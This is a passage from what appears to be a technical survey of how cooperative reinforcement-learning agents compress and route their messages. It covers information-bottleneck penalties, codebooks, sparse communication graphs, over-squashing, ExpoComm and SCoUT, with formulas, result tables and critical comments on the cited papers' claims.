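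Hallway, a game in which agents have to reach their goals at the same moment, shows that agents can need messages, but only a few. Of the methods that Zuo and colleagues compared, only theirs and MASIA won every time, and none of the methods without messages did. The agents trained with Zuo and colleagues' method had learned to leave out 99 percent of the messages.

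## Sending fewer bits (from 2019)

Gates reduce the number of messages, but an agent with an open gate may still send a whole hidden state when its teammate needs only a single bit. From 2019, researchers also tried to shorten the messages by penalizing the information they carry during training. Ideally, a message then keeps only what helps the receiver.

### A price on information

The entropy of a message is the average number of bits needed to record which message the sender chose:

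H(M) = −(sum over m of p(m) × log₂ p(m)).

Eight equally likely messages have an entropy of 3 bits. If a car sends "clear" 99 percent of the time and "at the crossing" otherwise, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. The mutual information between the sender's history τ and its message is

I(τ; M) = H(M) − H(M | τ),

where H(M | τ) is the entropy that remains once the history is known. If the sender adds no randomness, this remainder is zero, and the message reveals as many bits of the history as its entropy. Noise lowers the amount.

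The information bottleneck, an idea that Tishby and colleagues published in 2000, balances the usefulness of a summary against how much it reveals of its source. For a team of agents, training maximises

expected reward − β × I(τ; M),

where β is the price per bit. Suppose that car B in the two-car example knows whether it is at the crossing (one bit) and which of four roads it came by (two bits). The first fact saves the team 0.25 per step, and the second saves nothing. Sending everything scores 0.25 − 3β, sending the useful bit scores 0.25 − β, and silence scores 0. At any positive price the one-bit message beats the three-bit one, and it beats silence as long as β is below 0.25.

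A network cannot easily compute I(τ; M), because that requires p(m), the distribution of messages over all situations. The usual solution compares each message with a fixed reference distribution q(m), called the prior, which is typically normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ₀. The sender outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each value and adds random noise of that size, so gradients can pass through as they do in DIAL's noisy channel. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D between the sender's distribution and the prior, averaged over histories:

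average of D(p(m | τ) ‖ q(m)) = I(τ; M) + D(p(m) ‖ q(m)) ≥ I(τ; M).

The inequality holds because a divergence cannot be negative. A low penalty therefore guarantees that the message reveals little. For normal distributions there is a simple formula:

D = ½ × sum over values of [(μ² + σ²)/σ₀² − 1 + ln(σ₀²/σ²)].

The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. If μ is 0 and σ equals σ₀ whatever the sender has seen, the penalty is zero and the message is pure noise.

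Let B send one value with σ = σ₀ = 1 and a mean of +a for "clear" or −a for "at the crossing". Car A drives only if the value it receives puts the probability of meeting B below 10 percent, the break-even point for a collision penalty of 10:

| Mean ±a | KL penalty (nats) | Saved per step | Score at β = 0.01 | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
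| ±1 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.050 | −0.025 |
| ±2 | 2 | 0.220 | 0.200 | **0.120** | −0.180 |
| ±3 | 4.5 | 0.248 | **0.203** | 0.023 | −0.652 |

β is the penalty per nat. Raising it favours a fainter signal, and when β is 0.2, B does best to send only noise. If B used a second value to report its road, with means of −3, −1, 1 and 3, that value would add 2.5 nats on average without any benefit, so training would push its means to zero.

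The penalty can exceed the number of bits sent. Means of ±2 give a penalty of 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, although a choice between two alternatives carries at most one bit. The penalty is higher because B's messages form two clusters, while the prior is a single bell curve.

### Three methods from 2019

Variance-based control (VBC), from *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control* (Zhang, Zhang and Lin, 2019), uses a simpler penalty. Each agent computes Q-values from its own observations and sends messages with one value per action, which the receiver adds to its own Q-values. A message of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) raises every action's Q-value equally and cannot change which action the receiver chooses, so only differences between the values matter. VBC's training loss penalises the variance of the values in each message, which flattens messages unless the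 differences improve the team's estimates.

Before acting, an agent compares its two highest Q-values. If they are 0.1, 1.6 and 3.8, the gap of 2.2 exceeds a threshold of 1.0, and the agent acts without requesting messages. If the gap is too small, the agent broadcasts a short request, and teammates reply only if their messages vary enough. Suppose the Q-values are 0.1, 3.3 and 3.8, which leaves a gap of 0.5. Adding a reply of (0, 0.9, 0.1) changes them to 0.1, 4.2 and 3.9, so the agent switches from the third action to the second.

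In six StarCraft battles, VBC used a tenth to a half as much communication as competing methods and won about 20 percent more often. Zhang, Zhang and Lin also proved that a table-based version converges to within λNG of the best Q-values, where λ is the weight of the penalty, N is the number of agents and G limits how steeply the variance changes. This bound grows in proportion to N, though the actual error may be much smaller.

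Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, proposed NDQ, in which agents mostly act alone and write a separate message for each receiver. For a message from agent i to agent j, NDQ maximises

I(aⱼ; mᵢⱼ | τⱼ, other messages to j) − β × H(mᵢⱼ).

The first term measures how much the message reveals about the receiver's action beyond what the receiver's own history and the other messages it receives reveal, so repeating that information doesn't increase the term. In practice, a helper network learns to predict the receiver's action from its history and incoming messages, and a KL penalty replaces the entropy.

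NDQ fixes the variance of the noise in every message value at 1, so the penalty acts only on the means. The means of useless values end up near zero, and agents drop every value whose mean is below a threshold, which can shorten a message or remove it altogether. In StarCraft, agents could drop more than 80 percent of their communication without losing performance. Wang, Wang and colleagues say that agents coordinate with one or two "bits", but each of these is a message value that can be any real number.

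These savings may be partly due to the benchmark. Agents on many of the original StarCraft maps have little need for messages, so a method can discard most of them without having learned to encode important information compactly.

**IMAC.** Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, applied the information bottleneck most directly. They started from the physical channel. A noiseless channel with a bandwidth of B hertz and K signal levels carries at most 2B log₂ K bits per second, so if it has to deliver n messages per second, the entropy of each one, after rounding, can be at most

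(2B log₂ K)/n.

With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and four signal levels, the channel carries 4,000 bits per second. That allows 400 bits per message at ten messages per second and only 40 at a hundred, but a hidden state of 128 32-bit values takes 4,096 bits.

A normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so limiting the variance of messages also limits their entropy. IMAC sets this limit through the variance of the prior. Reducing that variance from 10 to 1 lowers the maximum entropy by about 1.7 bits per value. A central scheduler, trained under the same kind of penalty, combines the messages for each receiver.

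In a navigation task with 3, 5 and 10 agents, IMAC learned faster than TarMAC, SchedNet and two other systems. A prior variance of 1 worked best. Tighter priors removed useful information, while looser ones slowed learning. The slower learning is some evidence that surplus content in messages is itself harmful.

Wang, He and colleagues also tested four predators from each system against two prey from each system. They report that IMAC's predators beat all the others against the same prey, but their table shows this for only four of the five kinds of prey. Against SchedNet's prey, IMAC's predators scored 22.7 and TarMAC's 32.5. Agents also did poorly when the channel became much narrower than in training. Against IMAC's prey, IMAC's predators scored 44.6 without such a cut, but only 10.0 when they had trained with a variance of 5 and then had to send with a variance of 1. A rival system scored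 22.4 under the same restriction.

One reason may be that IMAC's network computes all the values of a message at once, in no particular order. If the channel delivers only the first four of sixteen values, they may not be the important ones. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) identifies this weakness and proposes computing the values one after another, with an extra training loss that rewards messages for remaining useful when cut short.

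### Redundancy at the receiving end

Receivers can also do the filtering. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents MASIA, in which all agents broadcast their observations and an attention network merges them into one vector, z. Two extra training tasks shape z. One network learns to reconstruct the true state from z, and another learns to predict future values of z from its current value and the team's actions. These tasks provide a much more direct training signal than a reward that depends on everyone's behaviour. Each agent then multiplies every value in z by its own learned weight between 0 and 1, so it can suppress what is irrelevant to it.

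Guan and colleagues motivate the weights with a small test at the traffic junction. Cars that could see one cell around them learned better policies than cars that could see nothing or cars that could see the whole map. The cars exchanged no messages, so the test shows that surplus information can hamper learning even when it comes from an agent's own sensors.

MASIA does not reduce traffic, because every agent still broadcasts at every step. *Communication-efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Spatiotemporal Information Hub*, by Ding, Lyu and colleagues, counts this traffic as quadratic in the number of agents and has them send their observations to a central hub instead. The hub fills in missing information from past steps and answers each agent's request with a summary weighted towards nearby objects. This makes traffic proportional to the number of agents, and it reduced the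 volume by a factor of up to 12.9. The agents then rely on a central machine while acting, although they can carry on without messages if it fails.

In *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective*, Sun, He and colleagues (2025) looked for redundancy inside the merged vector. Many of its values varied together, both in MASIA and in a system with gated senders. When they set random subsets of the values to zero, some of the resulting agents did better than the originals, so they conclude that the vectors contain harmful information. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each result comes from only a few episodes, and among many random subsets some will beat the original by luck.

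Their remedy, DRMAC, encodes the same messages twice, once with a slightly perturbed network, and measures the correlation Cᵢⱼ between value i of one version and value j of the other. It then minimises

sum over i of (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ × sum over i ≠ j of Cᵢⱼ².

Two values that are exact copies have C₁₂ = C₂₁ = 1 and add 2λ to the loss, while uncorrelated values add nothing. A separate network learns from the reward how strongly each agent should weight each value. DRMAC did best on almost all of eight tasks, and both parts were necessary in the one scenario where Sun and colleagues removed each in turn. This fits the limits of the correlation loss, since ten uncorrelated values may still all be irrelevant. DRMAC's agents still send everything to everyone, so the method helps agents use the messages they receive but does not reduce the amount they send.

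### Entropy and similarity as training targets

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure redundancy in the messages and train it away. They define two indices:

- The Information Entropy Efficiency Index (IEI) is the entropy of the values within a message vector, averaged over agents.
- The Specialization Efficiency Index (SEI) is the cosine similarity between two agents' messages, averaged over all pairs. It is 1 if the messages point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

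Lower values are supposed to indicate compact messages and distinct roles. The paper's introduction describes both indices as ratios to task performance, but neither definition includes performance.

They used the easy traffic junction, with up to five cars and one communication round. Both indices fell during ordinary training in all five systems, so they added the indices to the training loss:

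| | Success, ordinary loss | Success, with indices | Epochs to converge, ordinary loss | Epochs, with indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 0.715 | 0.998 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| IC3Net | 0.877 | 1.000 | 1,500 | 800 |
| TarMAC | 0.794 | 0.976 | 480 | 1,500 |
| G2ANet | 0.961 | 0.986 | 1,300 | 1,050 |
| MAGIC | 0.967 | 1.000 | 750 | 700 |

Success rose in every system, most in CommNet, but TarMAC took three times as long to converge. It may have kept improving past the point where it used to stall, but the conclusion that the indices speed up convergence does not hold for TarMAC.

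CommNet's improvement also depends on an unusually weak starting point. In 2016, Sukhbaatar and colleagues reported 99.7 percent success for CommNet on their easy junction, with the same number of cars and without the new loss. Results for CommNet vary greatly between implementations. Canesse and colleagues measured only 31.2 percent on an easy junction without vision, with a standard deviation of 19.2 points. The new loss may therefore have fixed a bad training run, which is useful but is little evidence about redundancy. Zhang and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, and they used both indices together, so their results do not separate the effects.

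There is also a problem with what the indices measure. The entropy of the values inside one vector is not the entropy of the choice between messages. The following cars send vectors of four values, choosing with equal probability where there is a choice:

| Possible messages | Entropy within the vector | Information about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| always (1, 2, 3, 4) | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
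| (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |

The message with the highest internal entropy conveys nothing, and the index would rate it least efficient for the wrong reason. Even the right-hand column measures only information about the sender, which may not be relevant to the task.

Similarity has the same weakness. If two cars report the same fact, one as 1 and the other as −1, the similarity is −1 and the messages look perfectly specialised, although they repeat each other. Two cars that are both about to enter a junction should probably send the same warning, even though their messages would then have high similarity. The penalties may still help as a general restraint on messages, much as CommNet's cars learned to send vectors close to zero, but the results do not show that the agents sent less redundant information. The experiments used at most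 five cars, so they also do not show whether the indices would help in a large team.

### Directed links

The other half of the same paper is about who sends messages to whom. Zhang and colleagues arranged agents in a directed acyclic graph, in which messages flow only one way and never return to their source. The first agents choose their actions and pass these on with their observations, and later agents adapt to them. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest path. If agent 1 sends to agent 2 and agent 2 sends to agent 3, the depth is two and agent 3 has to wait for two exchanges.

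Five agents with a vision range of one cell searched a 10 × 10 grid, in one task with identical agents and in another with different roles. These are averages over 100 episodes:

| | Identical agents: steps | Messages | Different roles: steps | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 25.6 | 343 | 52.6 | 842 |
| MAGIC | 13.5 | 331 | 38.8 | 1,257 |
| MAT-dec | 30.1 | 602 | 73.6 | 1,529 |
| HetNet | 14.3 | 249 | 25.9 | 435 |
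| Directed graph | 16.3 | 98 | 20.4 | 138 |

The directed graph needed by far the fewest messages in both tasks. The paper claims it also took fewer steps than all its rivals, but with identical agents both MAGIC and HetNet were faster. It was fastest only in the task with different roles, where it used about a third as many messages as HetNet. Shuffling the learned order made performance much worse in that task but made little difference with identical agents, which are interchangeable.

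These counts weight all messages equally, so they do not measure how many bits the agents saved. Depth could also become a problem in larger teams. The learned graphs had a depth of two, but if every agent received messages from all those before it, a hundred agents would need 99 sequential exchanges before the last one could act.

### Messages from a codebook

A penalty leaves each message value as a real number, but vector quantisation replaces the whole message vector with an entry from a short list. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, Farooq and Iqbal gave their agents a shared codebook of 16 vectors with 64 values each. The sender computes a vector, finds the nearest entry and transmits only that entry's number, which takes 4 bits instead of 2,048. The receiver then looks up the entry. During training, each entry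 moves towards the average of the vectors that senders assign to it, and a straight-through gradient bypasses the choice of entry.

Farooq and Iqbal penalized communication among four agents searching for targets on a 20 × 20 grid, each seeing a 5 × 5 area. The agents succeeded in 38.8 percent of episodes using 800 bits per episode. Agents that shared complete observations succeeded in 35.2 percent with 2,800 bits, and agents without messages in 13.8 percent. Much of the reduction in bits came from sending messages less often. Without the penalties, the same design used 2,891 bits and succeeded in 35.2 percent of episodes.

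They also trained separate teams of different sizes:

| Agents | Success | Bits per episode | Bits per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 421 | 210 |
| 4 | 38.8% | 800 | 200 |
| 6 | 35.1% | 1,350 | 225 |
| 8 | 31.8% | 2,101 | 263 |

The decline is striking because more searchers would normally make a search easier. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that the complexity of coordination grows with the square of N, that the agents' views overlap less, and that a 16-entry codebook may be too small for a large team. The overlap explanation is puzzling, because eight agents on the same grid should overlap more than two. Giving the eight-agent team a larger codebook would have tested the last suggestion. Without scores for silent teams at each size, the table cannot show whether communication or the task itself became harder. All teams also used the same training settings, which may have suited some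 sizes better than others.

### A hard limit on message size

Duan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, fixed the number of values in a message as a share r of the number in an observation. They started from GACG, a system that learns which agents should be linked, and added a KL penalty to its messages. Their system, BVME, did as well with short messages as GACG with long ones, or better:

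| Win rate in StarCraft | GACG, r = 30% | BVME, r = 5% | BVME, r = 7.5% | BVME, r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z (8 against 8) | 86.8% | 91.6% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| 8m_vs_9m (8 against 9) | 78.8% | 84.1% | 80.2% | 78.3% |

At 5 percent, agents send 83 percent fewer values. The benefit over GACG at the same message size was largest under the tightest limits. On the second map, plain GACG learned slightly better at 12.5 and 15 percent, apparently because the messages were already long enough and the penalty hindered learning.

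BVME helped much less when every agent could hear every other. With r at 5 percent, the win rate stayed at 86 percent on the first map and rose from 80 to 82 percent on the second. An agent with few links depends more on each message, so careful encoding helps it more.

The penalty works only if the receiver gets the noisy message during training. When Duan and colleagues applied the same penalty but sent the noise-free mean, win rates fell from 88 to 82 percent on one map and from 80 to 72 percent on the other. Without noise, a sender can encode details in tiny differences between values, as with DIAL, and these differences add almost nothing to the penalty. After training, BVME's agents do send noise-free means, so the measured saving is in the number of values, not in bits.

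### Separating the message from the memory

All these methods assume that an agent can change its message without harming its own performance. In CommNet it cannot, because the hidden state is the agent's memory, the basis of its next action and its message. Suppose a car has to keep track of its route, speed, position and several cars it has passed, while a teammate needs to know only the car's distance from the crossing. If the designer cuts the hidden state from 128 values to 8 to save bandwidth, the car has to fit everything it remembers into 8 values. The matrix that carries its memory forward also shrinks, from 16,384 weights to 64. Canesse and colleagues call this a double penalty because teammates receive less information and the sender itself becomes less capable.

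SLIM avoids this by using a separate output for messages. It encodes each observation as a vector, which goes to the agent's own policy at full size. A second small network compresses the same vector into a message of d values. The agent combines incoming messages using attention, then acts on the result and its own full-size vector in the same time step.

SLIM separates an agent's message more fully from its view of the present than from its memory of the past. The encoder takes only the current observation as input. For tasks that need memory, each agent stores all past messages, including its own, and attends to them with labels for sender and time. Its only record of its own past is therefore the compressed messages it sent. This may be why stored messages stopped helping at very low bandwidth in predator-prey. An agent could also keep its own full-size vectors without using any bandwidth.

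To compare systems fairly, Canesse and colleagues limit the product of three quantities: the share of teammates an agent sends to, the number of rounds and the number of values per message. With a budget of 64, an agent can send 64 values once to everyone, 32 values twice to everyone, or 64 values twice to half the team. At that budget SLIM matched or beat all its rivals:

| | Best other system | SLIM |
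|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, medium (steps) | 14.1 (CommFormer) | 12.6 |
| Traffic junction, easy (success) | 85.8% (IC3Net) | 99.3% |
| Traffic junction, medium (success) | 96.0% (CommFormer) | 97.2% |
| Navigation, 4 agents (reward) | 0.64 (TarMAC) | 0.81 |

As the budget fell from 64 to 1, SLIM's performance changed little, apart from a small drop at the traffic junction, while CommNet and IC3Net did poorly or collapsed. This is what the double penalty predicts. But TarMAC, which also separates the message from the hidden state, deteriorated on most tasks too, so the separation cannot be the whole explanation. Testing a version of SLIM with a shared hidden state would have isolated the effect of the separation.

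The largest difference came in navigation with 20 agents, where SLIM earned a reward of 0.95 and TarMAC 0.02. TarMAC was the only other method in that test, and its low score suggests that its training failed altogether. SLIM's reward was higher with 20 agents than with four, so the two settings probably differ in difficulty.

The budget leaves out packet headers, delay and lost messages. If every packet has a 100-bit header, cutting a message from four 32-bit values to one reduces the total from 228 bits to 132, a saving of 42 percent instead of 75. The budget also measures the share of teammates an agent reaches, not their number. A hundred agents that each send a single value to everyone stay within a budget of 1, but over separate links they make 9,900 deliveries per step.

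## Sparse networks for teams of hundreds (from 2020)

Gates and attention filter messages, but any agent may still need to exchange them with any other. From about 2020, researchers also began to limit the links between agents, so that each agent communicates with only a few teammates. Choosing which ones is difficult because each of the N(N − 1) directed links can be present or absent. This gives 2^(N(N−1)) possible communication graphs, as Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCoUT*. Three agents have 64 possible graphs, five have about a million, and a hundred have about 10^2,980.

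A network can avoid searching through all these graphs by scoring each link separately, but the value of one link depends on the others. If agent 2 already tells agent 1 about an approaching lorry, a link from agent 3 with the same information adds nothing. When agents choose a new graph at every step, they also have to work out from the team's reward which of their many choices helped.

### Learning which links to keep

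G2ANet (2020) learns the graph of links between agents in two stages. In the communicating version, which Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues call GA-Comm, "hard" attention keeps or drops each link, and "soft" attention then weights the links that remain. MAGIC (2021) can build a new graph between communication rounds, so an agent may hear from some teammates in the first round and others in the second.

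Both systems rely on a central program, called a proxy, that receives every agent's state, builds the graph and returns the combined messages. Dropping links saves no transmissions to the proxy, because every agent sends its state before the proxy drops any. All agents also need a perfect connection to the proxy while they act. According to Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues, proxies scale poorly because their input grows with team size.

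*Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CommFormer, which fixes the communication graph before the agents are deployed. For N agents, the graph is an N × N matrix α, with a 1 for each link and a 0 elsewhere. Training treats the entries as real numbers so that they have gradients, and alternates between improving the agents' networks on one set of episodes and improving α on another. The designer limits the graph to S × N² links by choosing the share S. When the agents act, attention gives zero weight to senders without a link.

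Hu and colleagues report that CommFormer performs nearly as well as agents that share everything. They also found that results in StarCraft varied considerably depending on which predefined graph the agents used. But a fixed graph suits a team with stable roles better than cars at a junction, where each car needs messages from whichever cars are nearby. A later version, in *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (2024), lets each agent decide at every step whether to receive messages. It performed about as well as the original in most scenarios.

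If S stays the same, the number of links still grows with the square of N. At S = 0.1, ten agents have 10 links, or one each, while a hundred agents have 1,000, or ten each.

Learning the graph also takes a lot of computation. The matrix has only 10,000 entries for a hundred agents, but training must compare pairs of agents throughout, as with TarMAC. When Vora and colleagues trained CommFormer with a hundred agents, it completed about 35 percent of the planned four million steps in six days, roughly four times as long as they allowed for their own system. At that pace, the full run would take about 17 days. The learned matrix also works for only one team size.

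In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Intelligent Information Aggregation*, Nayak, Choi and colleagues (2023) avoided these problems with a simple rule that linked agents within a certain distance of each other. Their agents learned to navigate with less training than agents in other systems that received more information, and the same network worked for different team sizes. They conclude that global information can overwhelm a learning agent.

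However, linking agents by distance can split a team into disconnected groups. This can happen even when every agent is linked to its three nearest teammates, although Nayak and colleagues state that this rule always produces a connected graph. If two groups of four agents are far apart, each agent is linked only to the other three in its group.

### Fewer links, more relays

Agents without a direct link can still exchange information if others pass it on, but each relay takes time. Suppose a hundred agents form a ring and each sends only to the next one. The team sends 100 messages per step, instead of the 9,900 it would send if every agent messaged every other, but information may need 99 steps to reach everyone. If each agent sends to both neighbours, the number of messages doubles and the longest route falls to 50 steps.

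A better graph can help only up to a limit. If every agent sends to one teammate per step, the number of agents that have a given piece of information can at most double each step. If one agent starts with it, at most 64 have it after six steps, so a team of a hundred needs at least seven.

Whether that is fast enough depends on the task. A map of fixed obstacles is still useful after seven steps, but a report that a car is at the crossing may not be.

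### Over-squashing

Relaying messages also means that a hidden state of fixed length must hold information from more agents. If each agent relays information to two others, who each relay it to two more, the number of agents within r links grows roughly as 2^r. After ten rounds, one vector may have to summarise what about two thousand agents have seen.

Researchers who study graph neural networks, in which the nodes of a graph exchange messages with their neighbours, call the resulting loss over-squashing. In *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring it by the derivative of one node's state with respect to a distant node's input. If the derivative is close to zero, slightly changing the distant input has almost no effect. Over-squashing can occur even when there are enough rounds of messages for the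 information to arrive.

Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, give an upper limit on this sensitivity. With agents as the nodes, it is

|∂hᵢᵐ/∂hⱼ⁰| ≤ (c × w × p)ᵐ × (Sᵐ)ᵢⱼ,

where hⱼ⁰ is agent j's input and hᵢᵐ is agent i's state after m rounds. The first factor describes the network: c is the steepest slope of its non-linear function, w its largest weight and p the number of values in the hidden state. The second factor describes the graph. The matrix S (unrelated to CommFormer's S) contains the weight of each link, and (Sᵐ)ᵢⱼ adds up all the routes of m steps from j to i, multiplying the weights along each route.

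Topping and colleagues use a binary tree as an example. Agent i has two neighbours, each of which has three links, one back to i and two outwards, and so on. If every agent averages its neighbours' states, an agent r + 1 links away contributes ½ × (⅓)ʳ to agent i's state. This is 1/162 at five links and about 1/39,000 at ten.

A larger hidden state can compensate for the loss, since its width p is in the first factor. In Di Giovanni and colleagues' experiments, wider networks carried information over longer distances. But width also raises sensitivity to irrelevant inputs as well as relevant ones throughout the graph, and can make a network generalise less well.

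Adding more rounds of communication generally does not help. If the number of rounds is about equal to the number of links between two agents, little of one agent's input reaches the other. Using many more rounds can shrink the training gradients towards zero, so the network stops learning.

The shape of the graph matters most. Di Giovanni and colleagues compared three graphs with the source and receiver equally far apart. At a distance of ten links, their formulas give a graph factor of about 1/38 for a ring with extra crossing links, 1/512 for a plain ring, and 1/7,200 for a tightly connected group attached to a chain. Networks had the most difficulty with the third graph and the least with the first.

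Commute time is therefore a better guide than distance alone. It is the average number of steps that a random walk along the links takes to get from one agent to the other and back. Adding well-placed links can reduce over-squashing because it shortens the commute time.

Low sensitivity to distant agents may even be an advantage. Di Giovanni and colleagues note that it reduces harmful redundancy when a task depends only on nearby nodes. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, doubt that over-squashing matters much in practice. They argue that the relevant information is usually close by, and that a network can process much of it separately instead of compressing it all together.

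They tested three methods of changing a graph's links on standard datasets for classifying nodes or whole graphs. The best accuracy rose from 77.7 to 81.3 percent on one dataset and from 66.5 to 72.9 percent on another, but fell from 60.6 to 58.4 percent on a third and barely changed on several more. This supports their conclusion that changing the links brings no consistent gain, though the larger improvements suggest that links matter for some tasks. The networks in this comparison did best with just two rounds on all seven node-classification datasets, so these datasets hardly test long-distance communication.

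All these results come from general graph learning, not from teams of agents. The theory assumes a fixed graph with two-way links and mostly covers networks that weight all neighbours equally, whereas agents often have one-way or changing links and can remember earlier messages. Over-squashing is still a plausible risk when an agent's decision depends on information relayed through many other agents. It matters less for cars that only need information about their own junction.

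### ExpoComm: links at doubling distances

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exponential Topology-Enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave up looking for the most useful teammates. Their system, ExpoComm, uses a fixed rule designed to spread information to everyone quickly. It numbers the agents in random order from 0 to N − 1, and each agent sends to the teammates 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places further along, counting round to 0 after the last agent. With eight agents, the links are:

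| Sender | 1 place on | 2 places on | 4 places on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Agent 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Agent 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In the static version, agents use all their links at every step. In the one-peer version, each agent rotates through its links, one per step, sending first to the agent one place ahead, then two places ahead, then four. News from agent 0 reaches agent 1 in the first step, agents 2 and 3 in the second, and agents 4 to 7 in the third. The number of informed agents doubles each step, which is the fastest spread possible when each agent sends one message per step.

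With a hundred agents, the distances are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64:

| 100 agents | Messages per step | Steps for news to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | 9,900 | 1 |
| ExpoComm, static | 700 | at most 5 |
| ExpoComm, one-peer | 100 | at most 7 |
| One-way ring | 100 | 99 |

(The formula printed for the one-peer version makes the rotation one step too short, so it would leave out the longest links.)

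The graph comes from distributed training, where many computers each train a copy of the same network and regularly average their results. Ying, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training*, proved that one full rotation gives every computer the exact average if the number of computers is a power of two. At each step, every computer averages its own value with the one it receives. With eight computers, each holds the average of two original values after the first step, four after the second and all eight after the third.

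This graph avoids the extra loss caused by distance. After three steps, each of the eight original values has a weight of 1/8, however far away it started. On a one-way ring with the same midpoint rule, a value that has travelled seven places has a weight of only 1/128. With a hundred computers, the rotation takes seven steps, and 28 of the values count twice because the distances overlap, so the weights are 1/128 or 2/128. Each value is still diluted about as much as in CommNet's average, so a better graph alone does not prevent dilution.

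Ying and colleagues say their work is meant for data centres, where designers can freely choose the connections, and not for wireless networks. This is a serious restriction for robots or drones, because ExpoComm orders agents randomly and an agent's partner may be on the far side of the map. On a shared radio channel, full broadcasting takes a hundred transmissions, the same number as the one-peer version. The one-peer version reduces traffic only if agents have separate links that work over any distance.

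Each ExpoComm agent keeps a running message rather than taking a plain average. At every step, it updates this message using its previous message and those it has just received. The one-peer version uses a recurrent network for the update, and the static version uses attention. The agent then chooses its action based on its own history and its current message.

The reward alone gives little guidance on what such a message should contain, so Li and colleagues added a second training task. If the simulator provides a compact description of the whole environment, a helper network learns to predict it from each agent's message. Otherwise, training makes messages from different agents at the same step more alike, and messages from distant steps less alike. This is almost the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' penalty on similar messages. ExpoComm's messages are meant to be redundant, since each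 one should summarise the state of the whole team.

Such a summary, held in a hidden vector of 64 values, cannot reliably preserve even one independent number from each of 99 teammates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ExpoComm may do poorly when one particular agent needs a message from another.

**ExpoComm's own tests.** Li and colleagues tested teams of 20 to 100 agents in twelve scenarios. In six of them, the agents decide when to inspect or repair parts of an engineering system, such as an offshore wind farm. The scores show by what percentage a team did better than rules written by experts, averaged over five training runs:

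| | No messages | CommNet | Random links, one each | ExpoComm, one-peer | ExpoComm, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent damage, 50 agents | 26.4 | 26.1 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 28.3 |
| Correlated damage, 50 | 24.8 | 26.1 | 34.6 | 43.8 | 40.0 |
| Wind farm, 50 | 62.5 | 53.7 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| Independent damage, 100 | 12.9 | −65.9 | 21.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Correlated damage, 100 | −40.2 | −82.8 | −65.1 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
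| Wind farm, 100 | 65.6 | 34.7 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 66.2 |

With a hundred agents, CommNet did worse than no communication in all three tasks. In the wind farm task it was 31 points worse, and the standard deviation between runs was only about 5, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This is some of the most direct evidence that averaging hidden states can fail in a large team, but it does not show whether the average lost too much information or training went wrong.

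The evidence for ExpoComm's particular graph is weaker. The agents with random links had the same memory and extra training task as ExpoComm's, so the comparison isolates the effect of the links. With correlated damage, ExpoComm did clearly better with 50 agents. With 100, agents with seven random links each scored 9.8 and static ExpoComm scored 17.3, a small gap given standard deviations of 32 and 23 points. The wind farm scores hardly differed.

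The other six scenarios take place in MAgent, a grid world for large teams. The one-peer version did best in most of the twelve scenarios, even though it sends the fewest messages. CommNet did about as well as ExpoComm in one MAgent game, where agents chase fleeing opponents. When Li and colleagues put trained agents into larger teams without retraining, both ExpoComm and the version with random links adapted well. Neither has to learn a separate weight for each pair of agents. Removing the memory or the extra training task made ExpoComm worse.

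### SCoUT: groups that change slowly

In March 2026, Vora and colleagues returned to learned links with SCoUT, a system that makes the choice of links easier to learn. At each step, an agent chooses an action, whether to send a message, and which one teammate should get it. A hundred agents therefore send at most 100 messages per step. Each agent has about a hundred messaging options, counting silence, so the number of possible graphs falls from 10^2,980 to about 10^200. Each message has 96 values and arrives one step later. The receiver uses attention to combine messages that arrive together into one vector, its mailbox.

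**Soft groups.** Every ten steps during training, SCoUT assigns each agent a share in several groups. A team of a hundred has ten groups in the Battle game described below. Suppose there are only two groups and three agents, with these made-up shares:

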